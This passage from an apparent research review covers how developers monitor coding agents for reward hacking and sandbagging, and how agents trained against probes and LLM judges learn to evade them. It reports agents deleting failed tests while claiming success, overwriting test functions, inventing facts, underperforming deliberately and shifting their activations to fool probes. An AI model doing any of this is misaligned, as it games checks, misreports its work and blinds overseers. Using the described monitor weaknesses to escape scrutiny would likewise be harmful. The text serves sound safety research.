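A developer can send the flagged runs to a second reviewer, either a person or a more expensive model. If this reviewer confirms 90% of the real hacks and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms, 8,550 real flags and 2,475 false ones remain of the original 59,000. Precision rises from 16% to 78%. If a person takes ten minutes to check each flag, checking all 59,000 would take about 9,800 hours, and checking the remaining 11,025 would take about 1,800.

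The second stage also discards 950 real hacks, which lowers overall detection from 95% to 85.5%. The calculation is too favourable if both stages make the same mistakes. The innocent runs that reach the second stage are those that looked most suspicious to the first monitor, and they may look suspicious to the second reviewer as well. If the second reviewer clears only half of them, precision rises only to 26%. A second stage that uses different evidence, for example by running the code on new tests, is more likely to correct the first stage's mistakes.

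*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, reports a staged review of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Claude Fable drafted detailed criteria for each misaligned behaviour. The researchers tried the criteria on 100 random runs and revised them after checking severe cases by hand. GPT-5.6 Sol then gave the cases flagged as severe a sceptical second review. About 2% of sessions contained severe overselling of success, and about 2% contained severe evasion of monitoring. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests.

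A human reader can also find what an automated auditor overlooks. In an experiment by Anthropic, an automated auditor identified only one of three models that the company had set up as saboteurs. A person found the evidence against the other two by reading some of the transcripts that the auditor had scored highest for concerning behaviour. The scores were therefore useful even though the auditor's conclusions about those two models were wrong.

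Reviewers would work faster if a monitor could show them where the hack was, but monitors are still poor at this. *Aligning Autoresearch* tested monitors on 169 transcripts in which the researchers had inserted hacking commands. GPT-5.6 Sol found 69% of the hacking commands, but only 55% of the commands it flagged were hacks.

People also make mistakes at the second stage. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of problems with its training environments, the tasks and scoring systems it uses to train its models. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in production for reward hacking, broken tasks or faulty configuration. Reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false positives, and the flawed environments had stayed in use for training.

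Long runs of false alarms may make human reviewers more likely to miss real hacks. Voss recounts a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe in which trained observers missed about 7% of the targets in images when targets were common and at least 30% when they were rare. In hospitals, 85% to 99% of patient-monitor alarms are false or need no action, and nurses stop responding to them. A reviewer who sees one real hack in every six flags could become careless in the same way. An automated second stage that filters out some of the false alarms before a person looks may therefore improve the person's judgement as well as save time.

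### Estimating how common hacking is

Hall and Thompson tested auditors on MALT and on a second dataset of risky behaviour by agents working for real users. They concluded that the auditors are extremely useful for measuring how common misconduct is, but are not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance.

Measuring prevalence is easier because errors can be corrected on average without knowing which alarms are wrong. If q is the share of all runs that the monitor flags, then

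p = (q − f) / (d − f)

In the example, the monitor flags 5.9% of runs, so the estimate is (0.059 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 1%, which is correct. But the result depends heavily on the assumed false-positive rate. If the true rate is 5% but a developer assumes 4.5%, the estimate rises to about 1.5%, and if they assume 5.5%, it falls to about 0.4%. A false-positive rate measured on MALT could easily be wrong by more than half a percentage point on another company's agents.

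Checking a random sample of flags is safer. If people review 600 of the 59,000 flags, they should find about 97 real hacks. Allowing for sampling error, this implies that the auditor caught between roughly 7,800 and 11,200 hacks in total. Dividing by the 95% detection rate gives a prevalence of about 0.8% to 1.2%, which is precise enough to compare two models or to see whether a change in training helped. Reviewing the sample takes about 1% of the work of reviewing every flag.

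The sample gives no information about the hacks the monitor missed, so the estimate still relies on a detection rate measured elsewhere. In the example, the monitor misses 500 hacks among 941,000 unflagged runs, or about one in 1,900, so a random check of 1,000 unflagged runs would probably find none. The 2% figures in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* have the same weakness, because the second reader could remove false alarms but could not recover cases the first had missed. MALT can't be used to estimate prevalence either. METR chose transcripts to review partly because they looked suspicious, and warns that the frequencies of its labels do not show how common the behaviours are.

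Even the best results fall well short of catching every case. An auditor that detects 80% of sandbagging would miss 2,000 of 10,000 instances. Most of the instances in MALT came from agents that METR had told to sandbag. Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more sandbagging, but each further detection would bring more false alarms, and some transcripts may contain no evidence of sandbagging. A developer can accept those misses when tracking a trend across thousands of coding runs, but not when a single undetected act could do serious harm.

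## Training an agent against its monitor

Nobody had trained the agents in MALT against the auditors that read their transcripts. When OpenAI penalised a coding agent for reasoning that set off its monitor, the agent learned to leave its plans out of its reasoning. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied which monitors and penalties keep working during this kind of training. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, without a chain of thought, so a monitor had to judge either the answer or the model's activations.

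### Three tasks with a loophole

| Task | Reward | Loophole | Hack the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solve medium and hard programming exercises | 3.0 for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | An answer can replace the function that runs the tests | Wrong code that passes the model's own test function |
| Answer a patient who suggests a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time | 1.0 for agreeing with a doctor's answer, 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient | Agreement earns partial credit | Agreeing with wrong suggestions |
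| Write a one-paragraph biography of a famous person | Points for the number of facts, the share that are true and the quality of the writing | The number of facts counts double | Inventing details |

No prompt suggested cheating, and the model had seen no examples of it. Even so, without a monitor, the model learned to hack in all ten coding runs. In the biographies, the score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of facts that a checker could confirm fell from 23% to 11%.

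Wong and colleagues ran each experiment ten times with different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training problems. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 16 problems, and training reinforced the answers that scored above the average for their problem. A coding run lasted 400 steps, or about 100,000 answers. The researchers counted a run as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct answers, or if the model had almost stopped trying to solve the problems.

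They used two kinds of monitor. For the coding task, the first was a probe that read the agent's activations. It was trained on other datasets of deception, sycophancy and sandbagging, so it had seen no examples of this loophole. The second was an LLM judge, Qwen3 235B, with almost 60 times as many parameters as the agent. It read the problem, the answer, a description of the grading, and a general account of reward hacking that did not mention the loophole. The agent lost 3.0 points for each alarm, the same number it gained for a correct answer.

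### Accuracy before training was a poor guide

On a labelled set of coding answers, the judge was 86% accurate before training and the probe was 76% accurate. Both failed as penalties, because the model still learned to hack in most runs. The final models solved about as many problems as the model had before any training.

To test whether low accuracy was the cause, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with 90%, 70% and 50% accuracy by randomly flipping some of the true labels. The simulated 90% and 70% monitors prevented hacks and preserved what the model learned at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

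The rewards explain why a 90%-accurate monitor can work. A hack earns 3.0 for passing and 0.5 for compiling, and the monitor catches it 90% of the time:

3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8

An honest attempt earns 0.5 for compiling and succeeds about 35% of the time, which was the average when hacking took off. The monitor wrongly penalises it 10% of the time:

0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25

Honest attempts therefore pay better. More generally, if P is the penalty, d the detection rate, f the false-positive rate and s the share of honest attempts that succeed, honesty pays better when

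P(d − f) > 3.0 × (1 − s)

With a penalty of 3.0 and a 35% success rate, d − f has to exceed 0.65 for an honest attempt to earn more than hacking on average. It is 0.8 for the 90% monitor but only 0.4 for the 70% monitor, so with the 70% monitor hacking earns an average reward of 1.4 and an honest attempt 0.65. By this measure, the 70% monitor is poor, and it did well in the comparison only because the real monitors did so badly.

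Judging by its performance before training, the judge should have done much better than the 70% monitor. It caught 67% of hacks and flagged 3.5% of innocent answers, so its detection rate minus its false-positive rate (d − f) was about 0.64, almost enough to make honesty the better strategy. But in the first three runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The probe is harder to compare because it caught only 51% of hacks before training, and this low detection rate may explain some of its disadvantage.

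The same three researchers had found the opposite a year earlier in *Steering RL Training* (2025). A probe that was about 80% accurate during training resulted in no hacking, while a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate resulted in an average hacking rate of 15%. That experiment had three seeds and stopped at 200 steps, and the 15% came from a single run.

### Errors an agent can learn

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of an agent's early hacks are plain and 10% come with a reassuring explanation. A judge catches 95% of the plain hacks and 20% of the explained ones, or 87.5% overall. If a hack gets a reward of 3.5 when missed and 0.5 when caught, plain hacks average 0.65 and explained ones 2.9. Training reinforces the explained hacks until they are the only kind left, and the judge's detection rate drops to 20%. If a monitor instead caught a random 87.5% of hacks, both kinds would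 average 0.875, and the agent would gain nothing by adding explanations.

Something like this happened with the real judge. The hacks it missed were more likely to contain explanations and what looked like careful testing. An explanation followed the code in 29% of hacks when the judge was monitoring, compared with 5% without a monitor. Each of these features was only weakly correlated with the judge's mistakes, so no single one accounts for the failure. The judge's instructions had warned it not to trust explanations. Shiromani and Richter's monitor had a similar warning, and misleading reasoning still swayed it.

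Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effect of patterned errors. They trained two small models on sums with decimals, deliberately adding errors to a perfect checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format also caused only a delay, because the models learned to avoid that format.

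Checkers that consistently accepted a particular kind of wrong answer did lasting damage. When the checker passed any answer that was close enough, progress stalled because almost every wrong answer earned full reward after about 50 steps. When it passed any answer containing the word "python", the model began to write imitation program output with made-up results, and ended with 0.6% of its sums correct, compared with 85.6% under the perfect checker. When the word was "Certainly", the model still did the arithmetic and levelled off at 64.3%.

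The false-positive rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. It could be very low in a run that later collapsed, because it is an average over what the model writes at that point, and training changes what the model writes. One pattern of errors caused a collapse, while a similar pattern with a strictly higher error rate caused only a plateau.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of imperfect checkers and similarly concluded that whether the agent can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Random errors can still be harmful. In one of these studies, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, close to the 76% it scored with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when the rewards for only 30% were reversed. Gupta and Joshi also note that almost all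 published error rates come from fixed collections of answers. One checker in their survey rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.

### What a stronger judge adds

Wong and colleagues tried four judges with between 235 billion and about a trillion parameters. Their accuracies on the labelled answers were fairly similar, from 85% to 92%. Once training began, the more capable judges, as ranked by an independent index, tended to lose less accuracy. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as judge hacked less and solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Yet the two judges had been equally accurate before training, so a developer who tested them in the usual way would have had no reason to prefer GLM 5.1.

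Four judges are too few to establish a trend. Letting a judge reason before scoring made Qwen3 235B more accurate by the end of training but GLM 5.1 less accurate. With reasoning switched on, GLM 5.1 seemed easier to mislead with comments that justified replacing the test function.

These results favour a more capable supervisor, but they also show that a large capability gap does not guarantee detection. A model with 4 billion parameters learned to get past a judge with 235 billion. It could do this without understanding the judge, because training reinforced whichever of its tens of thousands of answers scored well.

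Gupta and Joshi conclude that larger judges are not reliably safer. They cite a study in which researchers gave judges answers with no content, such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B approved 81% of these answers, Qwen2.5-72B 67%, GPT-4o 15% and OpenAI's o1 6%.

Adding more judges may not help much either. After the agent had learned to get past Qwen3 235B, Wong and colleagues showed its answers to the other three judges, which had not been used in that training. Their accuracy also fell, by 30% to 34%. This fits a result in Gupta and Joshi's survey, where nine leading judges made such similar mistakes that together they were worth about two independent votes.

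### Probes and the agent's own activations

Training changes the numbers inside an agent's network (its activations) as well as its words, so a probe may have less of an advantage over a judge than it appears to, even though an agent can choose its words more easily than its activations. Wong and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can evade a probe. In semantic evasion, the agent writes answers that the probe would have misread even before the agent was trained. In representation evasion, the agent's activations change, so the probe gives the same text a lower score. The researchers measured representation evasion by running the same text through the original and trained models and comparing the probe's scores. They call the difference representation drift.

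Semantic evasion came first in every run with a probe penalty. The activations shifted only after hacking had become common, and mostly in the layer that the probe read. The penalty was the agent's only information about the probe. The shift in activations is more worrying than semantic evasion because it might also disable other tools that read a model's activations, and nothing in the answers would reveal it.

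Wong and colleagues then trained a new probe to recognise the loophole, using answers from three unmonitored runs. When they repeated those three runs with the probe as a penalty, the agent never learned to hack and the drift was zero. On seven new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the average drift was −0.32 on a scale where scores run from 0 to 1. That was at least as large as the drift with the original probe, −0.24. A small change in the order of the problems was enough for the agent to start learning to evade the probe. Few developers could afford to train a large model once without a monitor just to prepare a probe for an identical second run.

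In another run, the agent never hacked, but a probe with a very sensitive threshold at first flagged about 60% of its answers. The agent's activations gradually shifted until the probe flagged almost nothing. A developer who looked only at the answers would have called the run a success, but Wong and colleagues tested the probe on a stored set of hacks and found that its detection rate had fallen from 89% before the run to 48% after it.

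One defence is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, which reads the agent's text but does not change as the agent trains. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes an experiment in which such a copy scored answers for harmfulness. The activations changed far less than when researchers trained directly through the probe. But the agent could still optimise its text for the score, and after long training its answers became moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless.

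Probes look stronger when no agent trains against them. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) made an ordinary version and a reward-hacking version of each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to tell the two versions' activations apart, then tested them on versions whose training data contained 5% to 90% hacking examples. Measured against GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers, the probes' F1 scores on these mixed versions ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. F1 combines precision and detection rate, and its maximum is 1. The signal was strongest early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's, so a monitor that stopped reading halfway would suit Llama but not Qwen.

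### Setting the penalty

With the 90%-accurate simulated monitor, the average rewards for the three penalties that Wong and colleagues tried would be:

| Penalty per alarm | Hacking | Honest attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 2.15 | 1.40 |
| 3.0 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 6.0 | −1.90 | 0.95 |

In the experiments with real monitors, small or infrequent penalties had no effect. Hacking still increased the agent's total reward after the penalties were subtracted, so the agent had no need to evade the monitor. Hacking became rarer as the monitor accounted for more of the total reward (a correlation of −0.65), but evasion then became the easiest way to get more reward. With probes, the activations also drifted further as the monitor's share of the reward grew, though this correlation was weaker.

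Very strong penalties caused a different failure. When the penalty rose in proportion to the probe's score, up to a maximum of 6.0, 40% of runs ended with a model that wrote trivial or empty answers, which the probe did not flag. Suppose an agent solves 20% of its problems and a probe wrongly penalises 20% of its honest attempts by 6.0 each. An honest attempt then earns 0.5 + 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.1 on average, while useless code that compiles and that the probe does not flag earns 0.5.

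Screening drops flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. With probes, this completely prevented representation drift, but agents still found hacks that the probe had misclassified from the start. Screening had no benefit when judges did the flagging.

Easier problems also reduced hacking, even without a monitor. The model initially solved the standard coding problems about 20% of the time. On an easier set, which it initially solved 49% of the time, it learned to hack in only 60% of unmonitored runs, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling training to 800 steps made almost no difference, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

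The training method may explain this. It reinforces an answer according to how many standard deviations its reward is above the average for that problem. If 20% of the answers are correct and the rest merely compile, the average reward is 1.1 and a hack worth 3.5 is two standard deviations above it. If half are correct, the hack is only one standard deviation above the average, and the correct answers receive as much reinforcement as the hack.

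Wong and colleagues combined these lessons in the other two tasks. They lowered the alarm thresholds, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, chose a more capable judge and used the probes for screening.

| Task | Monitor | Effect of the original design on hacking | Effect of the improved design, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical chat | Probe | None | −22.4 |
| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 |
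| Biography | Probe | None | −9 |
| Biography | Judge | None | −86.2 |

In medical chat, both improved designs reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of performance. The improved judge also eliminated the hack in the biographies, but the writing did not fully recover. A checker could confirm 32% of the facts, compared with 49% after training without the loophole. The biography probe had caught 68% of hacks in advance tests, but only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

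The lower thresholds produced many false alarms. In advance tests, the improved medical probe caught 75% of hacks and flagged 48% of innocent answers, while the original threshold caught 18% and flagged 10%. That many false alarms would make the monitor unworkable for a human reviewer, but in training nobody has to read them, and each one only means discarding an example. A threshold that suits an auditor may therefore be much too high for training.

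Experiments with lie detectors also suggest that a detection rate can be too low to be useful. Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained models against detectors of varying sensitivity in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. When a detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the model answered the great majority of questions deceptively. This happened with the training method Wong and colleagues used, in which the model keeps trying new answers. Deception stayed far lower with DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers and so gives the model less chance to discover what a detector misses.

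### Labelling attempts as well as successes

In one of Wong and colleagues' failures, four of the ten runs learned to hack even though the researchers had used the true labels to screen out every reward hack, so inaccurate monitors were not the cause. Their definition of a reward hack covered only hacks that worked. The training data therefore still included answers that replaced the test function but failed, and answers that replaced it and also solved the problem. The models learned to replace the function from these answers.

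Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, built a monitor to recognise attempted shortcuts, whether or not they succeed. For example, deleting a failing test counts as an attempt even if another test still fails. They collected 173,561 records of Qwen3-8B working on programming problems, some of which had tests it could edit. A GPT-5.4 judge labelled most of the records, and simple rules labelled the rest. On the problems in the test set that had editable tests, there were 2,478 attempts and 333 successes, so a monitor trained on successes would learn to treat most attempts as innocent.

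Jiang and colleagues compared the two kinds of label by grading monitors on AUROC (guessing scores 0.5), using only comparisons between records of the same problem. On problems with editable tests, monitors trained on successes scored between 0.13 and 0.65 at recognising attempts, and most did worse than guessing. The same kinds of monitor scored at least 0.94 when trained on attempts. The gap was much smaller on problems where the agent couldn't change the tests.

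HackTrace gives each piece of the agent's text a suspicion score, based on activations from two of the network's layers, and averages the eight highest scores. The agent has already computed these activations, so HackTrace needs no second model. The full version adds other readings of the activations and simple features of the finished files, such as which test cases have disappeared. It caught 99% of shortcuts at a 1% false-positive rate, while a prompted copy of Qwen3-8B caught 68%. The file features alone scored 0.985, close to the full version's 0.997. Kezendirane's fixed rules had similarly outdone language models on known tricks.

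In the training experiments, the agent earned 1 for passing the visible tests, minus a weight λ times the suspicion score, which ran from 0 to 1. Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of passing solutions were cheats. When λ was 2 or 10, that share fell to between 1% and 5%, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%. When λ was 0.5, the penalty had almost no effect. At that weight, a cheat that passed the tests but received the maximum suspicion score still earned 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while an honest failure earned 0.

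Jiang and colleagues also trained an agent against a classifier that judged the files only by their wording, but this penalty did not keep working. By step 240 the classifier's score had dropped from 0.96 to 0.14, and 46% of the passing solutions were cheats again. HackTrace, which was not used in this training, still flagged 96% of them. The extra judges in Wong and colleagues' experiment were also not used in training, but they did much worse. A monitor kept out of training may be most useful if it relies on a different kind of evidence from the one used as a penalty.

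HackTrace's probes were harder to evade than most of those Wong and colleagues tried, but the test was also easier. Like the probe built from earlier runs, they were trained on the same model's shortcuts on the same kind of task. The agent also had far fewer chances to find their weaknesses. A 120-step run contained about 960 attempts, compared with roughly 100,000 answers in a coding run by Wong and colleagues, and even the longest runs lasted only 360 steps. The prompts also allowed the agent to take shortcuts, so the results do not show how well the method works on an agent that discovers shortcuts during training. On a different set of programming tasks, one version of the probe scored 0.917 without retraining, while the version that did best in the original tests scored 0.634.

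## What a single record cannot show

When an agent deletes a failing test, its transcript contains the deletion, and a monitor such as HackTrace only has to recognise it. Sandbagging is harder to detect because it depends on what the agent could have done as well as what it did. An agent that solves 8 of 20 problems may be doing its best, or it may be able to solve 16. If its transcript would look the same in both cases, even a very capable supervisor can't tell which is true by reading it. Telling them apart requires evidence of how the agent performs under other conditions.

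Computer scientists call a rule of this kind a 2-safety hyperproperty, meaning that it takes a pair of runs to show that a system has broken it. Several kinds of misconduct resemble sandbagging in this way:

| Conduct | What one record contains | What would settle the question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting a test | The deletion | The record is enough |
| Sandbagging | A poor result | The same task when the agent has a reason to do well |
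| Sycophancy | An answer that agrees with the user | The same question from a user with the opposite opinion |
| Coding an applicant's nationality in the tone of a summary | An unremarkable summary | The same application with a different nationality |

The last row comes from the MONA loan experiment.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained a set of models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they underperformed unless the prompt contained a secret password. The team could prove that a model was sandbagging by supplying the password and comparing the scores. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models without the password, and got most of the set wrong. Transcripts did not reveal which models had learned to imitate a weaker model, and some models that were not sandbagging looked suspicious because they had odd habits. Training on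 one correct demonstration restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging.

Other sandbagging agents leave traces. The auditors tested on MALT caught about 80% of cases, helped by what the agents wrote in their reasoning. How much a single record reveals therefore varies from case to case.

### A limit on every monitor

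Xin Xu measures that degree in *The Oversight Gap*, using a standard statistical result about balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violating runs that a monitor flags and the share of clean runs that it passes, so a monitor that guesses scores 50%.

The other quantity is the total variation distance, or TV, which measures how far the records of clean and violating runs differ. Take any group of possible records and ask how much more likely a violating run is than a clean run to produce a record in that group. TV is the largest difference that any choice of group can give. It is 0 if both kinds of run produce the same records equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same record. The bound is

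balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2

The proof is short:

1. A monitor that reads one record at a time divides all possible records into those it flags and those it passes. Call the flagged group F.
2. The detection rate, d, is the probability that a violating run produces a record in F. The false-positive rate, f, is the same probability for a clean run.
3. Balanced accuracy is the average of d and 1 − f, which equals 1/2 + (d − f)/2.
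4. TV is the largest difference that any group can give, so d − f for the group F is at most TV. Putting TV in place of d − f gives the bound.

A monitor that decides partly at random is a mixture of deterministic monitors, so it can't beat the best of them. A monitor reaches the bound if it flags exactly the records that violating runs produce more often than clean runs do.

Suppose that a supervisor looking for sandbagging can see only whether an agent gave up early, and flags every agent that did:

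| Sandbagging agents that give up early | Honest agents that give up early | TV | Best balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.2 | 60% |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 100% |

In the second row, the supervisor catches 60% of the sandbagging agents and passes 60% of the honest ones. A smarter supervisor with the same evidence cannot do better, because the proof holds for a supervisor of any ability.

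The bound also limits what a penalty can do in training. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, where honest attempts succeeded 35% of the time, honesty earned more reward on average only if the penalty exceeded 1.95 divided by d − f. If TV is 0.2, the penalty has to be above 9.75, more than three times the one they mainly used, and much of it would fall on honest attempts. If TV is 0, no penalty is large enough.

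A high total variation distance (TV) does not guarantee that anyone can find the difference. In the cheating-string example from the informed oversight problem, honest and cheating strings almost never coincide, so TV is very close to 1, but no feasible computation can separate them. The bound limits what an ideal reader could learn from a record, and a real monitor may learn much less.

### Changing what the supervisor sees

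TV depends on which part of a run the supervisor receives. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk and planted single faults in otherwise correct runs. In one type of fault, the agent issued a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible. The customer received the same reply as in a correct run, so TV was 0 for a judge that read only the request and the reply.

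That judge, a model with 14 billion parameters, still flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in the four categories that left the reply unchanged, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often, so these rates are not evidence of partial detection. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. The instructions also mattered. When the model saw every step but had to judge only the reply, the gap between its flag rates for faulty runs and their clean counterparts was 69 percentage points instead of 100.

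### Missing evidence and missing instructions

Xu tested the same two causes of failure in a larger experiment on leaks of private data. A user asks an online service for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and an assistant states a value. The value belongs to the user in a clean run and to another customer in a leak. There were 40 kinds of detail, each with four interchangeable values, and a coin toss decided which value belonged to whom, so a leaked address looked exactly like a correct one and TV was 0. Xu then raised TV by making some leaks give the wrong kind of detail, such as a blood type instead of a delivery address. When 20% of leaks did this, TV was 0.2.

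Nine models served as monitors, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. At TV = 0 they scored about 50%, the best possible score. At TV = 1, when every leak was a blatant mismatch, they averaged only 60.9% and the best scored 70%. A 20-line program that checked whether the value belonged to the right category scored 100%. More capable models did not do detectably better, but with nine models the comparison could have detected only a large effect.

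Much of the shortfall arose because the monitors had not been told what to look for. When Xu instructed seven of them to check whether the value was the right kind for the request, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. At TV = 0 the same instruction made no difference, as the bound requires. The remaining 16 points are unexplained, and ability may account for some of them.

Xu also tested what would help at TV = 0, where one record contains no evidence. The service handled the same request again with another customer's data in the system, so the monitor could compare the two answers. If the value changed, the answer depended on data that should have been irrelevant.

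| What the monitor had | Without a rule for comparing | With a rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One record | 50.5% | 50.4%, imagining the second run |
| Records of two real runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One record and the user's true value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

Imagining the second run did not help. The imagined value matched the real one 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for picking one of the four values at random, because the models usually repeated the value they had already seen. When Xu offered "cannot verify" as an answer to undecidable cases, the models chose it only 12.6% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean runs.

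These percentages concern data leaks in scripted exchanges, and the monitors were much less capable than current models, which may notice a blood type in place of an address without prompting. No agent had trained against the monitors or expected a check. The percentages therefore can't be used to predict how often a monitor will miss reward hacking, and Xu describes the connection to sandbagging as an analogy. The bound does apply to both, because its proof covers any kind of misconduct. It doesn't prevent a monitor from detecting an edited test file, since TV is close to 1 if the monitor sees the edit. But it rules out detecting sandbagging from one record if the sandbagging leaves no trace.

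GPT-4o and Gemini sometimes described a reward hack correctly and then failed to flag it. Better instructions might fix that, but they can't help a supervisor detect a hack when the record contains no evidence of it.

### Running the agent again

A second run helps only if the supervisor knows which differences matter, because language models vary their wording from run to run. In one of Xu's tests, monitors that compared only the requested value caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Monitors that treated any difference as suspicious caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean runs. When Xu repeated the experiment with sycophancy, two real runs and a rule gave an average score of 83.9%, with individual models ranging from 50% to 100%.

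If the agent's success depends partly on chance, one extra run is not enough. Xu shows that the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the difference to be detected. Suppose an agent normally solves 50% of a set of problems but only 40% when it is sandbagging. A standard statistical test needs about 400 attempts under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the agent solves 45% when sandbagging, the test needs about 1,600. An agent that recognises the check can also behave well during it.

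Partial reruns can expose reward hacking that an agent's reasoning conceals. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* describes a model that finds the answer to a mathematics problem in the problem's ID number, then writes out working that never mentions it. The method cuts the reasoning off at several points, makes the model answer at once and records the reward. A model that has found the loophole can earn the reward after a small part of its reasoning, while one that solves the problem needs most of it. In mathematics, the method detected hacks over 65% better than the strongest 72-billion-parameter monitor that read the reasoning, and in coding it did over 30% better than a 32-billion-parameter one. The method works only if exploiting the loophole is easier than doing the task.

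### Reading many transcripts together

A supervisor that can't rerun an agent may still have thousands of its transcripts. Suppose an odd command appears in 2% of an ordinary model's runs and 6% of the runs of a model that has learned a hack. If the supervisor only checks whether one transcript contains the command, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.04, so balanced accuracy is at most 52%. With 200 transcripts from one model, the supervisor can flag the model if eight or more contain the command. This flags the hacking model about 92% of the time and the ordinary one about 5% of the time, but it doesn't identify which runs were hacks.

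*Detecting safety violations across many agent traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which Xu describes, applies this idea to reward hacking. Stein, Brown and colleagues argue that judges reading one transcript at a time provably miss failures that extend across several. They combined evidence from sets of 10 to 600 transcripts to find reward hacking and misuse spread over many runs. Xu creates the comparison by rerunning the system under changed conditions, while they look for patterns in runs that have already happened. Their method therefore suits cases such as the Hugging Face incident, in which the evidence was spread over many agents.

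Giving a monitor more material may not be enough. Xu also cites work by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland on attacks that an agent builds gradually over a series of code changes. Monitors that saw more of the raw history remained easy to evade. Adding a monitor that tracked suspicious links between changes cut the evasion rate from 93% to 47%.

Comparing groups of runs can also reveal hacks that nobody has thought to look for. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, describe a tool for doing this:

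1. A language model summarises each action in general terms, leaving out details of the particular project.
2. The tool places similar actions close together on a two-dimensional map.
3. For each group of runs, such as those of one model, it highlights the areas where that group's actions are unusually common.
4. A person reads examples from those areas and decides whether they are misconduct.

On Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code removed from a project, the map for the model MiniMax-M2.5 had an unusual cluster of commands that read the project's history. The history still contained the original code, and the agent was copying it. After the organisers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

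Individual transcripts contained evidence of this hack, but a judge could easily mistake it for ordinary work. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar command from another test, it described the command as routine until they told it about the exploit. In each of three sets of runs, a reviewer using their tool reached the first confirmed hack within four actions on average. Picking actions at random took an average of 6, 29 and 91 actions in the three sets.

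The researchers then put examples of hacks found this way into the prompts of ordinary monitors. At a 5% false-positive rate, GPT-4.1's detection rate rose from 36% to 44%, but the stronger GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 86% to 58%, perhaps because the examples made it worse at finding other kinds of hacks. The tool needs a suitable comparison group. A hack that is equally common in every group won't stand out, and one that occurs in a single run may not form a cluster.

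*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) compares judges that saw one transcript with judges that saw several. Its benchmark, TRACE, has 517 synthetic coding transcripts, of which 249 are innocent and 268 contain hacks of 54 kinds. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read transcripts one at a time and 63% when it read them in groups. The score is the average of the F1 scores for hacks and for innocent transcripts, and tossing a coin for each transcript would score about 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most from groups of ten, improving by 34 points. When it read transcripts one at a time, it raised no false alarms but missed most of the hacks.

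Most of the benefit came from moving from one transcript to five, and moving to ten added little. Judges also identified the type of hack better when 90% of the transcripts in a group contained no hack than when 25% did. This is encouraging for ordinary use, where most runs have no hacks, but less so for training, where a successful hack can spread to nearly every run.

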